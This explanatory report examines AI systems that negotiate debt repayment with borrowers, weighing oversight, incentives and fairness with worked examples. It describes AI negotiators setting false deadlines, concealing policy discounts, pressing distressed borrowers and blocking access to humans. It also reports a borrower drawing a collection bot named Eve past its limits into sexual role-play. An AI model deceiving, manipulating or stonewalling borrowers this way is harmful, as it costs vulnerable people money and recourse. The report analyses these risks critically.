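# AI systems that negotiate with consumers about debt and credit: fairness, oversight and accountability

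## How an AI system negotiates with a borrower

An AI negotiator is a system that discusses terms with a consumer on a firm's behalf and can agree to them within set limits. It runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can hold a conversation and follow written instructions. Lenders and debt collectors use AI negotiators by phone and text message, mostly with people who have fallen behind on consumer debt. Most of the evidence comes from that setting, so findings about late personal loans may not apply to mortgage applications or insurance claims.

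Automated debt collection is older than LLMs. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier dialogue systems that delivered fixed notices and could not bargain. Separate decision models worked out repayment terms outside the conversation, so nothing a borrower said during a call could change the offer before it ended. An LLM can both talk with the borrower and work out the terms. Supporters say this helps reach borrowers whom no human collector would have had time to call, while critics worry about how automated pressure affects people who are short of money.

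### What a borrower can bargain over

Wang and colleagues, who worked with the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, reduce the negotiation to four terms. The lender can waive 0 to 30% of the debt, ask for a first payment of 5 to 50%, allow 1 to 14 days for that payment to arrive, and spread the rest over 3 to 24 monthly instalments. These ranges come from one research design for one market. Elsewhere, the parties may also discuss late fees, the interest rate or a pause in payments. Lenders often use "hardship terms" as a group name for options that make repayment easier for a borrower in difficulty.

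Taking more time to repay usually costs the borrower money. Extending a car loan, for example, can add interest and leave extra payments at the end of the term, according to PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (2026).

The terms also depend on one another. If a borrower settles a debt for $1,500 and pays $300 immediately, the remaining $1,200, leaving interest aside, costs $400 a month over three months or $100 a month over twelve. The borrower may be able to afford only the longer plan. Wang and colleagues projected one borrower's finances under three repayment schedules, holding everything else constant. Six instalments pushed the borrower's assets below zero. Twelve and eighteen both kept the borrower solvent, but eighteen slowed the lender's recovery considerably, and the researchers judged twelve the best balance. A lender that insists on fast repayment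 can therefore recover less than it would have by waiting.

### Why the bargain is unequal

The lender cannot see the borrower's savings, income or other bills, and the borrower does not know how much the lender would concede. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the model playing the lender had instructions to offer no discount except in extreme hardship, although 30% was possible. The model playing the borrower had a list of the negotiable terms and a hint to ask for the maximum concession, information that few real borrowers have.

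Lenders also have ways to estimate what they don't know about a borrower. Nutun, a South African collections company, runs an AI debt collector named Zoey that draws on years of behavioural and credit data. Cline (2026) reports in *AI debt collector rakes in R10m per month* that Zoey estimates each customer's chance of paying and the amount within their means, and changes its manner as the call goes on. The customer has no similar estimate of what Nutun would accept.

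A borrower may negotiate a debt once or twice in a lifetime, while a collector can compare thousands of calls and change its method. Nutun's South African chief executive, Robert Amoils, said the company had altered Zoey's "harshness" about five months earlier. Net results improved in some parts of the portfolio, but the change worked less well in others.

Many borrowers have a poor understanding of their position. In *Everyone is unique*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,000 real conversations between collectors and debtors and found legal misconceptions, weak financial knowledge and inconsistent reasoning. One debtor dared the collector to sue and "throw me in jail", which the researchers classified as a lack of legal awareness.

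Borrowers are also under more time pressure than lenders, because they have rent due on a fixed date while a lender with thousands of accounts can wait on any one of them. PYMNTS reports that 45% of subprime consumers, meaning people with weak credit records, fell behind on bills after a financial shock. Nearly half of the consumers who covered a cash shortfall said doing so made their next paycheck or bills harder to manage. A borrower in that position who agrees to pay today may fall behind on next month's bills as a result.

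### Reservation values and the zone of agreement

Suppose a borrower owes $2,000. The lender would accept as little as $1,300, and the borrower can pay at most $1,600 without missing rent. These two limits are the parties' reservation values, the worst terms each would accept. The range between them is the zone of agreement, where both parties prefer a deal to no deal. A deal in this range creates a surplus of $300, which the lender and borrower divide between them.

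At a settlement of *p* dollars, the lender gains *p* − 1,300 and the borrower gains 1,600 − *p*. The lender's share of the surplus is (*p* − 1,300) ÷ 300.

| Settlement | Lender's gain | Borrower's gain | Lender's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,350 | $50 | $250 | 17% |
| $1,450 | $150 | $150 | 50% |
| $1,580 | $280 | $20 | 93% |
| $1,750 | $450 on paper | −$150 | outside the zone |

A deal at $1,750 is probably the worst of the four, even though it looks best for the lender. The borrower cannot keep to it without missing rent, so it is likely to fail after a payment or two. The lender then has to start again with a borrower in worse financial trouble.

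The lender's $1,300 depends on what it could get without a deal. Suppose it would otherwise sue, with a 75% chance of recovering the full $2,000 and costs of $200. The lawsuit is then worth 0.75 × $2,000 − $200 = $1,300. If filing costs fall to $50, the lawsuit is worth $1,450 and the surplus shrinks to $150, even though the borrower's circumstances are the same. David Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor who studies debt cases, says in The New York Times' *It’s Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026) that the marginal cost of these suits has in fact fallen. Debt buyers can now profit from smaller balances.

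A concession is a move by one party toward the other's position. A small concession can do more to make a deal possible than a large one. If a lender opens at $1,900 and comes down to $1,700, it has conceded $200, but the borrower may still be unable to pay. A further concession of only $120, to $1,580, makes a deal possible if the borrower can pay that amount.

The example also shows why an affordability estimate can help or hurt the borrower. A lender that knows the borrower's limit is $1,600 can avoid proposing $1,750, but it can also hold out for $1,580, nearly the most the borrower can pay.

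### One call, step by step

An AI system that negotiates by phone usually runs three programs in sequence. Speech recognition turns the borrower's words into text, a large language model (LLM) chooses a response, and speech synthesis reads it aloud. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes a Thai system that allows about one second per spoken turn.

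The system starts the call by confirming that it has reached the borrower. A relative or flatmate may have answered, and telling them about the debt would be a breach even if the disclosure were correctly worded. Under Thai rules, a collector who reaches anyone other than the debtor may ask only where to contact the debtor. Once the borrower has confirmed their identity, the system gives its own name and the creditor's, and states the amount owed.

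Software can enforce that order by locking some steps until others are complete. In one arrangement that Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues describe, the system cannot look up the account until the person has confirmed their name, and it cannot mention the balance until the lookup has run. For the borrower in the example, the lookup would return the $2,000 balance, the number of days overdue and perhaps a record of earlier calls.

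The borrower explains that their employer has cut their shifts and that they can't afford $2,000. The LLM has to recognise this as a request for better terms and decide how to respond. In the design that Wang and colleagues tested, each turn has three parts: private reasoning, a message to the other party, and a formal action, which is to ask for, accept or reject a value for one of the four terms. Because the action is separate from the message, the software has a clear record of what the parties have agreed, even when their wording is loose.

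Each amount must be checked against the lender's policy before it reaches the borrower. In many commercial systems, separate software called an offer engine decides which terms the LLM may present. For example, the engine might permit a settlement of $1,600. If the borrower explains that this would leave nothing for emergencies, the next permitted offer might be $1,500, with $300 due on Friday and $100 a month for a year. Creditors may limit repeated requests for payment, and the practice procedures that Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues generated allowed between one and three such requests.

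If the borrower accepts, the system confirms the plan during the call. The borrower's commitment to pay a stated sum by a stated date, such as $300 by Friday, is called a promise to pay. Zowie's *How does debt collection automation work?* (2026), a page from a company that sells these systems, calls the result a binding plan. According to the page, the system then follows up on promised payments and reopens the conversation if the borrower breaks the arrangement.

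The system must next log the call with an outcome code, which is easy to get wrong. A dispute coded as a refusal to pay could send the borrower straight back into the calling queue. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues ran 43 scripted scenarios with simulated customers, most of them about debt. A small LLM without special training recorded the correct outcome in 22, and after training on generated procedures, it did so in 40. Even before training, however, the model had almost no trouble with what customers told it.

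AI systems should hand some calls to a person. Zoey passes complex arrangements to a live agent with a full summary, so the customer doesn't have to repeat the story, according to Cline. Zowie leaves disputes, sensitive situations and exceptions to staff, and PYMNTS reports that lenders' staff review cases where the terms are still too high for the borrower. Handoffs can fail. Futurism describes a man who could not at first get a collection bot to connect him to anyone. A transfer also has limited value if the employee can only read out the same offer. Proper human review means that someone with the authority and information to change the outcome reconsiders the case.

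### Which component decides the terms

The same conversation can run on quite different machinery, and a borrower on the phone would have little chance of telling which.

In the simplest design, the LLM sets the terms itself. Wang and colleagues gave their lender model a written list of permitted values and advised it to seek a first payment of at least 25% and to prefer short schedules. The model then chose terms based on the borrower's account. Because the advice only guides the offer, two borrowers with identical accounts can get different terms if one argues better. This may be desirable when the better argument truthfully describes hardship, but not when the borrower is merely more fluent.

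The same researchers tried adding two more LLM components. A planner sorts the borrower into one of four groups, each with its own strategy and range of outcomes, and a neutral judge reviews each proposed move before the lender's model revises it. This makes the decision more deliberate, but language models still carry out every step.

An offer engine uses ordinary code, rather than the LLM, to decide which terms a borrower can be offered. Zowie's *What is AI debt collection?* (2026) describes a version in which the same account state always returns the same allowable terms, and the LLM only puts them into words. Zowie sells this design and presents it as the safer one. Its central claim is that the LLM has no authority to agree to $1,200 if the engine never returns that amount.

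However, how much the engine controls the bargaining depends on how wide the "set of allowable terms" is. An engine that returns one offer at a time controls the bargaining completely. One that returns everything from $1,300 to $2,000 sets only the limits, and the LLM chooses where to open and how slowly to come down. In the running example, the whole $300 of surplus lies within those limits, so an engine can guarantee that every deal complies with policy while having no influence on who gets most of the gain.

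Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues also control the wording. Their LLM can only pick numbered sentences from a catalogue that the creditor has approved, which has 57 entries in a typical deployment, and the software fills in names and amounts from its own records. A compliance officer can read the catalogue in an afternoon. Using a fixed catalogue makes the system less flexible, and it guarantees only the wording of the sentences. The same deployment had 35 rules about conduct, but software could check only 8 of them. The other 27 were plain-language instructions that the model might not follow.

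In every version, the deployer, which is the firm that uses the system with consumers, sets the discount limits, the caps on repeated requests and the point at which a person takes over. However its components are arranged, the system will not produce hardship terms that the deployer has not authorised.

### Unfair concessions and manipulative tactics

A concession is unfair if the consumer cannot afford it, makes it on the basis of false or withheld information, or makes it when the lender's own policy allowed better terms. The $1,750 settlement is unfair because the borrower cannot afford it. Other cases are less obvious. Suppose the lender's policy grants a 30% discount to anyone who has lost a job, which would reduce the $2,000 debt to $1,400. The borrower mentions losing a job, but the system offers $1,580, and the borrower, who has never heard of the policy, accepts. The borrower can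 afford this amount and everything said in the call was true, but the settlement is still unfair because it is $180 more than the policy required.

The phrase "available under the lender's own policy" should cover only terms that the policy grants to people in the borrower's circumstances. The lender in the example would take $1,300 from anybody if it had to, and if that alone made $1,300 "available", every settlement above it would be unfair and bargaining would be impossible. Under the narrower reading, a borrower who has no claim to special treatment, knows the facts and accepts $1,580 has made a poor bargain but not an unfair concession. The definition does not settle whether a lender ought to take 93% of the surplus from someone in difficulty.

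A manipulative tactic influences a choice by deceiving a person, exploiting a weakness or hiding options, instead of giving true and relevant reasons. For example, the system sets a false deadline when it tells the borrower that the $1,580 offer expires at midnight, although the offer engine would return the same terms the next day. The tactic is manipulative even if $1,580 is a good deal. A polite and honest call can still end in an unfair concession because nobody checked the borrower's budget. Statutes define manipulation and unfairness in their own terms.

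True statements are harder to classify. In one of the real exchanges that Yang and colleagues reproduce, a human collector warns that after three days of delinquency the lender will report negative records to the credit bureau, which could significantly affect the debtor's credit. The debtor replies that this is a threat. The researchers label the reply as poor awareness of responsibility.

Both readings have some merit. A borrower deciding whether to pay this week needs to know about a report that will follow next week, and a collector who kept quiet to spare their feelings would be withholding a relevant fact. But the warning helps only if payment would prevent the report. If the lender has already filed it, the warning frightens the borrower without giving them a reason to act. A system that describes the damage but leaves out a hardship plan that would avoid it is hiding an option. Repetition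 also changes the character of the warning, since the borrower learns nothing new from the fourth mention. Yang and colleagues seem to recognize the difficulty, since elsewhere in the paper they describe some LLM collectors as "subtly coercive" for stressing legal consequences without acknowledging the borrower's distress.

To judge such a sentence, a reviewer therefore needs to see the account record and the list of available terms as well as the transcript, and to know the lender's reporting practice.

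### How widely lenders used these systems in 2026

The available figures come from the companies themselves. Altur, a Mexico City start-up that collects debts for banks, told WIRED that its AI agents place over 2.5 million debt calls a month, a figure Futurism repeats. The company says in its launch post on Y Combinator's *Altur* page that it collected more than $6 million in its first six months in Mexico using only AI agents. Banks can pay Altur by the minute or have it act as the collector for a fixed fee plus a component tied to the amount collected. Under the second arrangement, Altur earns more from a $1,580 settlement than from a $1,400 one.

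In June 2026, Nutun reported that Zoey had been working on the company's own debt portfolio for a year, across more than 80,000 accounts, and had made over 1.8 million calls in the previous month. Executives said recoveries were close to R10 million a month, though the chief analytics officer, Frikkie Craucamp, put the latest month at almost R7 million, which works out to less than R4 a call.

Call counts are a poor measure of how many people negotiate with a machine. Cline reports that Craucamp estimated one day's work would bring about 90,000 attempted calls and 230 hours of talk. That is roughly nine seconds per attempt, so most of those calls must have ended before anyone discussed terms. Altur's count of 2.5 million probably overstates the number of negotiations to a similar degree.

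The use of AI to negotiate with borrowers appears to be growing, though its scale is less clear. By late September, Nutun was preparing to launch Zoey, its AI debt collector, globally in November (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Nutun eyes global deployment of AI debt collector*). The company already serves clients in Britain and the United States. In December, PYMNTS described AI as starting to handle parts of the loan workout process, such as arranging payments under a lender's rules and helping borrowers choose a hardship programme.

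## The case for AI negotiators under oversight

Supporters of letting AI systems negotiate with borrowers accept that the systems make mistakes, but argue that well-supervised ones would still treat people in debt better than collectors do today.

Many of the people who make this case have a stake in it. ACA International (2021), the trade body for American debt collectors, asked federal agencies to recognise the benefits of AI, and ACA International counted help with flexible repayment plans among them. Yang and colleagues, several of whom work at Ant Group, argue that large teams of human collectors are expensive and prone to error, which leads to low recoveries and poor service. At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

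1. The fair comparison is with human collectors as they are, including their errors and the incentives they work under.
2. A firm that uses an AI negotiator can inspect its instructions and record every call.
3. Once the firm finds a fault, it can correct it everywhere.
4. Conversation becomes so cheap that even small debts can receive individual terms, at any hour.
5. Some borrowers will discuss hardship more readily with a machine than with a person.
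6. Therefore, borrowers will get better treatment from an AI negotiator under effective oversight than they get from human collectors now.

### The complaint record

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) received about 387,400 complaints about debt collection in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). It had received 207,800 in 2024 and 109,900 in 2023 (CFPB, 2025, as reported in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB releases annual report on Fair Debt Collection Practices Act FDCPA*, 2025). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported more than 400,000 complaints in 2025, about half of which described the calls as harassing, fraudulent or threatening, according to FOX6's *Debt collection calls spiked in 2025*. The CFPB shares its complaints with the FTC, so the two totals probably overlap. In Britain, members of the Credit Services Association (CSA) received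 106,166 complaints in 2023/24 (CSA, 2025).

Every year since 2013, the most common complaint to the CFPB has been that a collector was pursuing a debt the consumer did not owe. The bureau's more detailed figures for 2024 can help identify which problems an AI negotiator might reduce.

| Complaint in 2024 | How common | Likely effect of an AI negotiator |
|---|---|---|
| The debt is not the consumer's | 60% of complaints about debts not owed | Little, because the error is usually in the records |
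| The amount is wrong | 91% of complaints about false statements | Little, for the same reason |
| Frequent or repeated calls | 51% of complaints about communication tactics | Software can cap calls, but it also makes them cheaper |
| Contact after a request to stop | 34% of complaints about communication tactics | Software can block further calls |
| Obscene, profane or abusive language | 10% of complaints about communication tactics | Probably a large reduction |
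| Threats of arrest or jail | 3% of complaints about threats and legal action | Approved wording can rule them out |

The complaint totals therefore support the case less than they first appear to. An AI negotiator that works from the same faulty account file as a human collector will ask the same wrong person for money. Its advantage lies in avoiding abuse, threats and unwanted calls, which are serious but make up a smaller part of the total.

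The recent rise in complaints is also weak evidence that collectors have become harsher on the phone. The CFPB attributes much of the rise to consumers finding unfamiliar debts on their credit reports, and says that credit repair firms and others misuse its complaint system. Of the 2025 debt collection complaints sent to companies, they closed 66% with only an explanation and paid money in 0.1%. Many complaints may have lacked merit, or companies may have judged their own conduct too generously.

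### Why some collectors are harsher than others

Some lenders collect debts in their own name, while others hire an outside agency that collects in its own name. *The Economics of Debt Collection* (Fedaseyeu and Hunt, 2018), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, uses FTC complaints to estimate that an outside collector generated about ten times as many complaints as one working in the lender's name.

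The true gap between agencies' and lenders' complaint rates was probably smaller than tenfold. Fedaseyeu and Hunt divided the complaints about lenders by the number of all bill collectors in the country, including those at outside agencies, which understates the lenders' rate. Agencies drew about three-quarters of complaints, so a tenfold gap implies they employed roughly 30% of collectors. Dividing the lenders' complaints by the other 70% gives a gap of about seven to one. The industry also disputes how the FTC classified the complaints.

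Some of the remaining difference may come from the accounts. Agencies usually receive a debt after the lender has failed to collect it, so they deal with more people who cannot pay or who deny owing anything. Fedaseyeu and Hunt draw the opposite conclusion, noting that agencies handle fewer accounts than lenders but still produce more complaints.

Many agencies work on commission, which gives them one reason to press hard. The median rate was 26% in a 2012 industry survey. The borrower from the previous section who has lost a job should pay $1,400 under the lender's policy. At 26%, the agency earns $364 from that settlement, but about $411 if the borrower agrees to $1,580. It gains $47 by not mentioning the discount, and it bears none of the cost if the borrower then misses rent.

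A lender that harasses its own customers may lose business to a gentler rival. But if both lenders hire the same collection agency, borrowers get the same treatment from either, and neither lender loses customers over it. The average agency had 422 clients. Fedaseyeu and Hunt argue that avoiding this competition is a key reason lenders outsource collection. They do not think harsh collection is always bad for consumers, since lenders might refuse to serve some risky markets without it.

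Both incentives remain when an AI negotiates. Altur, for instance, can take a fee tied to the amount it collects, much as a human agency does. But a collector on commission may feel the incentive during every call, while a firm that uses AI acts on it when it sets discount limits and writes instructions.

Because of the complaint gap, the standard an AI negotiator has to meet also depends on whom it replaces. The same system might improve on an outside agency's poor record but do worse than a lender's own staff.

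### What a firm can inspect and correct

Much of what a human collector does comes from habit and mood. With an AI negotiator, more of it comes from files that an examiner can read. Yang and colleagues, for example, trained a debt collection model by rewarding it for whole conversations according to a formula:

*reward* = *w*₁ × *value of the agreement to the creditor* + *w*₂ × *quality of the interaction*

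The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how much each part counts. Another language model estimated interaction quality by scoring empathy, respect, transparency and communication. An examiner could see that the formula has no separate term for whether the borrower can afford the plan, although an earlier training step screened replies for feasibility. Nobody can inspect a human collector's priorities this directly, though a commission contract shows them almost as clearly.

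A formula or set of instructions shows what the firm asked the system to do, but the system may do something else, so the firm also needs recordings.

Human collectors' calls can be reviewed too. CFPB examiners reviewed student loan collectors' phone calls and letters and found that the firms had used false company names and had failed to disclose that they were debt collectors. The firms agreed to rewrite their scripts. Rewriting a script also corrects a fault centrally, so the advantage of AI here is one of degree. Employees can forget or ignore a new script, while a software change takes effect on the next call.

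The reliability of the correction depends on where the fault lies. If the offer engine lacks the job-loss discount, a programmer can add it and check that it applies to every eligible account. If the LLM sometimes fails to recognise that a borrower has lost a job, new instructions may reduce the errors without eliminating them. Changes can also have mixed effects, as Nutun found when it altered the harshness of its AI collector. A firm can use the same control to make every call gentler or harsher overnight.

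### Small debts and difficult conversations

A human collector's time is expensive compared with a small debt. Suppose someone owes $120 and an agency earns 26% of whatever it collects. Full payment earns the agency $31.20, which covers about 75 minutes of work at $25 an hour, including time spent on unanswered calls. A settlement at half the balance covers about 37 minutes. That leaves the collector little time to ask about the borrower's budget or compare repayment plans. If an automated conversation costs a few cents a minute, the lender can afford to do both.

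However, a drawback of low costs is that they make small debts worth pursuing, just as cheap court filings have made smaller balances worth suing over. A lender might once have abandoned a $120 debt because it was not worth the cost of the calls. With cheaper calls, some borrowers will receive individual terms on debts that nobody would otherwise have asked them to pay.

ACA International emphasises that AI lets consumers get information and services when it suits them, often outside business hours. This benefit is clearest when the borrower starts the conversation. Someone who works nights could ask for a longer repayment plan at 2 a.m. But US rules presume that calls from a collector before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. are inconvenient.

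Some evidence supports the claim about hardship. Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors* describes a study in 11 European countries in which the predicted probability of feeling stigmatised was 11% with an AI system and 19% with a person. But borrowers who feel less judged may not disclose more, and disclosure helps them only if the lender responds with better terms.

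### The conditions the case depends on

"Effective oversight" in the conclusion means meeting six conditions. The firm sets limits in advance, tests the system before release and monitors it afterwards. Borrowers can reach a person and obtain redress, and an identifiable firm is accountable for the result. The argument depends on all six. Suppose, for example, that the system offers $1,580 to every borrower who has lost a job, when the policy entitles them to $1,400.

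Without limits set in advance, nobody could show that $1,580 was a mistake. An inspector would have the instructions and the recording, but no rule to compare them with.

A tester could catch the fault before release by having a simulated borrower mention losing a job and then checking the offer. A lender that skips testing leaves real borrowers to discover the problem. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has tried to encourage better habits through *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from the FCA's live testing programme.

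Testers cannot foresee every way a borrower might describe losing a job, such as saying only that the shifts have stopped. Monitoring is meant to find the cases that testing missed. Without it, the firm may never learn of a fault, so being able to correct it everywhere has little value. Complaints are a poor substitute, since a borrower who has never heard of the discount has no reason to complain.

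Some borrowers have problems that the software cannot resolve, such as a debt run up by an identity thief. In Financial IT's *As Missed Card Payments Rise, FICO Recommends Using AI in Collections*, FICO, which sells credit software, recommends automated negotiation of payment plans but says the AI needs to stop and hand over to a live agent when necessary. Without a live agent, these borrowers are worse off than with a human collector, who could at least ask a manager.

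Correcting the software helps future borrowers, but those who have already overpaid still need redress for the $180 they lost. The lender may have to find people who do not know they lost anything. The FCA's *Consumer Finance Regulatory Priorities* (2026) includes making sure that consumers can complain when things go wrong.

All of this costs money, so some firm must have a reason to pay for it. If the lender can blame the company that built the system, and that company can blame the lender's settings, neither has much reason to look for errors. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers as well as financial firms.

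Many firms may fall short of these conditions. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers have warned of enforcement over AI failings the regulator detected at more than 200 financial companies. The figure covers AI in financial services generally, and it is unclear how many of the failings involved borrowers in debt.

### Unexamined records and shared mistakes

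Recording every call helps only if someone examines the recordings. Nutun estimates 230 hours of talk in one day, and listening to all of it would take 33 people seven hours each. A firm that hired that many reviewers would lose much of the saving that made AI attractive.

Outside scrutiny may also be shrinking. The CFPB can supervise debt collectors with more than $10 million in annual receipts from consumer debt, but in 2025 it was considering supervising fewer of them because the compliance burden might outweigh the benefits. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) replied that without supervision the bureau would be far less likely to spot problems.

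Supporters have a good answer to the concern that there are too many calls for people to review. Software can transcribe every call and flag those in which a borrower mentions losing a job but gets no discount, so people have far fewer to check. If a fault comes to light years later, a regulator or court can also search the complete archive. Neither safeguard works if the firm chooses not to examine its records and nobody can force it to.

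Uniform behaviour creates a different problem, because one mistake can affect every borrower. Suppose 3,000 borrowers a month qualify for the job-loss discount. If 5% of human collectors forget it and calls are evenly spread, 150 borrowers a month pay too much. A fault in the offer engine affects all 3,000, or about 100 a day, so it harms more borrowers in two days than the forgetful collectors do in a month. After a full month, borrowers have agreed to overpay by a total of $540,000.

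A fault that affects every eligible borrower is also easier to find. A reviewer who checks 20 randomly chosen calls from eligible borrowers has a 64% chance of catching at least one of the human errors, whereas any one of those calls would reveal the faulty engine's problem. The lender can also introduce a new version gradually. If it starts with 5% of borrowers, the fault affects about 35 people in the first week instead of 700. This protects borrowers only if someone checks the early calls before the lender expands the release.

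One lender's precautions may not be enough if many lenders rent the same system. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reports that the FCA sees a risk in depending too heavily on these providers. Borrowers could encounter the same fault at every lender that uses a shared model, leaving them as little choice as they have when every lender hires the same collection agency.

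## The case for leaving negotiation to people

Opponents of AI negotiators doubt that firms will supervise their systems as carefully as supporters hope, because a firm that earns more by recovering more debt will tune its system for recovery. Borrowers in distress are the least able to resist this, or even to notice it. Software also lacks a human collector's freedom to bend a rule. Automated calls cost so little that small, old and mistaken debts become worth pursuing, and a borrower wronged by the system may have nobody to appeal to.

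Most of these arguments come from consumer groups and public officials, who tend to ask for stricter rules and a way to reach a person rather than a ban. Samuel Levine, New York City's consumer protection commissioner, complained in October 2026 that companies "hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints" and worried that AI would make this worse (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). Engineers could fix some of the faults that critics describe, but other objections would remain even if the software worked perfectly.

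### Software faults and a settled debt

*AI Debt Collection Flaws* (David, 2026) reports that Credit Nirvana, an AI debt collection platform in India, left a secret key in a web page's code that gave access to 315,000 call recordings. A separate login fault exposed 6.6 million accounts, some of which held identity cards and full credit reports. The company fixed both faults on the day it learned of them. A call centre with human staff could have made the same mistakes. But the case counts against one advantage that supporters claim for AI, which is that examiners can review an archive of every call, because thieves can use that archive too.

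In May 2026 WIRED reported that the American collection company ProCollect had pursued a man named Ben for $266 from a dispute with a former landlord, although he had already settled it. In Futurism's retelling, an AI voice agent called Eve phoned him, asked whether he would like to pay by card or bank transfer, and would not connect him to a person. Ben had assumed that asking about repayment structure would get him transferred. Instead, he tested the system's limits and drew it into a mildly sexual role-play in which he was tiny and his debt was a giantess. After a few minutes he reached a human, who confirmed that he had settled the debt.

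This is one man's account, not the finding of a court or regulator, and Futurism's version includes no response from ProCollect. If the account is accurate, the company could find out that Ben owed nothing, but Eve either lacked that information or did not use it.

Engineers could fix most of this. The system could treat "I've already paid" as a dispute, stop asking for money and transfer the call. A catalogue of approved sentences would have prevented the role-play. Human collectors have also long called people about debts they do not owe, but a human collector could probably have checked Ben's claim within a minute or two. Ben was sure of his facts and confident enough to toy with the caller. Someone with poorer records might have paid the $266 twice.

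### Why mistaken debts become worth pursuing

Lenders often sell overdue accounts to debt buyers, and errors can be introduced as the records change hands. Borrowers may not recognise the company that contacts them, which makes a mistake harder to spot. Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that the debt buyer LVNV Funding filed nearly five times as many cases in 2025 as in 2019 in the four states with available data. It accounted for 23% of all the 2025 filings. These figures cover lawsuits rather than AI calls, but a National Center for State Courts report, mentioned in The New York Times, raised the possibility that AI filing systems are partly driving the increase in debt claims.

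The economics of calling are similar. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 old accounts of $120 each and earns 26% of what it collects. Only 2% of the debtors will pay if called. Per account, human calls cost $2.50 and automated calls cost 30 cents. Having an employee check the records first costs another $2 per account.

| | Human collectors | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | $6,240 | $6,240 |
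| Cost of calls | $25,000 | $3,000 |
| Profit without checking | −$18,760 | $3,240 |
| Profit with checking | −$38,760 | −$16,760 |

Suppose a debt collection agency has a list of 10,000 people it would not call if it had only human collectors. With an AI system, it would call them, but only if it skipped checking that they owed the money. If 5% of the accounts were settled or belonged to somebody else, 500 people would get calls about money they did not owe. Some of them might pay to make the calls stop.

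The best reply is that AI can make checking cheaper too, but the time saved in early tests would still leave checking costing more than calling earns. The Los Angeles Superior Court is working with Stanford researchers on AI tools for reviewing debt documents. Pew reports that in preliminary evaluations, people using AI made 53% fewer errors and took 33% less time than people working without it. Cutting the cost of checking the 10,000 accounts by 33% would bring it down to $13,400, about four times the profit from calling.

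Better software therefore helps only if the firm has a reason to use it, and compensation could provide one. If the agency had to pay $7 to each person it wrongly pursued, it would lose money on these accounts. If only one in ten of those people claimed, the payment would have to be about $65 to have the same effect.

### Tuning a system for recovery

CollectWise, a start-up that automates debt collection, has advertised for an engineer to improve its voice agents' "containment, conversion, liquidation rates, and customer satisfaction". Containment usually means the share of calls that end without a transfer to a person, and a liquidation rate is the share of debt a collector recovers. The advert also asks for guardrails and compliant wording, so recovery is not the company's only aim. But none of the four measures shows whether borrowers can afford what they agree to, and a system can improve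 its containment by making staff harder to reach. Entrepreneur's *People hate AI customer service chatbots* blames endless chatbot loops on companies that measure success by deflecting customers instead of solving their problems.

*AI in Consumer Finance* (2026), an analysis by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, argues more broadly that incentives often lead firms to adopt AI systems before anyone has validated them. Cloud computing companies earn money when banks use more AI, whether or not it helps the banks' customers. Executives gain recognition for adopting AI and cutting costs, and investors reward rapid growth. Consumers have little influence because firms often bundle AI into services that people already use. The analysis calls weak redress and opaque pricing "predictable features of the current incentive landscape".

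This argument concerns firms' incentives and does not measure harm to borrowers. It probably applies more strongly to debt collection than to most financial services, because borrowers cannot switch collectors the way dissatisfied customers can switch banks. Consumer Reports has since proposed a "Consumer Welfare Standard" for how AI systems should treat the people they serve.

Supporters can reply that a firm seeking the most money has good reason to be patient. Suppose it tries two scripts, each on 100 borrowers who owe $1,200 apiece. With the first, it presses for $300 today. Sixty borrowers pay, but 50 of them then miss rent and pay nothing more. The other ten later clear their debts. With the second, it offers a plan of $100 a month for a year, which 70 borrowers complete. The other 30 pay nothing.

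After one month, the first script has collected $18,000 and the second $7,000. After a year, the first has collected $27,000 and the second $84,000. An engineer who compares the scripts after a month will choose the one that is worse for both sides. Measuring results over a year would correct this, but an agency that keeps each account for only a few months has less reason to wait.

Measuring results over a longer period does not remove every conflict of interest between lender and borrower. A borrower who has lost a job and qualifies for a $1,400 settlement might reliably pay $1,580. A system that conceals the discount from that borrower earns the lender an extra $180, even in the long run. Engineers could make the system disclose the discount, but only if the lender wanted them to.

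### Borrowers in distress

A firm can harm vulnerable people without targeting them. If it compares scripts by how much money they bring in, pressure will look most effective with frightened or exhausted borrowers, because they give way most easily. These borrowers may also be the least likely to complain, so the firm could not tell from collections or complaint counts that it had chosen a harmful script. The harm could also be hidden in average satisfaction scores if most other customers were content.

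*Vulnerable People Trapped in ‘AI Doom loops’* describes a survey in which 90% of finance leaders believed that AI could worsen bias and digital exclusion for the customers who need the most support. Only 23% were confident that their own approach posed little or no risk. Even so, 88% of the organisations had increased their use of AI with customers over the previous year. The leaders' opinions are about AI in general and do not show how often borrowers come to harm.

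Conversations about hardship also tend to be complicated. In 2023 the CFPB concluded that the effectiveness of chatbots "wanes as problems become more complex", according to Inman's *Regulators are tracking complaints about deficient financial chatbots* (2023). The chatbots the CFPB examined were far weaker than the models available in 2026, so the finding is a poor guide to what current systems can understand.

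The best reply is that software can check every call for signs of distress, while a tired collector near the end of a shift may miss them. A firm could send anyone who mentions illness, eviction or skipped meals straight to a specialist. This would help borrowers who describe their trouble, but it would do less for those who agree to everything to end the call, because they sound much like borrowers who can afford to pay.

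### Collectors who bend the rules

Suppose a borrower's father has just died, and the lender's policy makes allowances for job loss and illness but not for bereavement. An offer engine would return the standard terms. A human collector might set the file aside for a month without telling anyone. The collector would be breaking a rule, but many people would think this was right.

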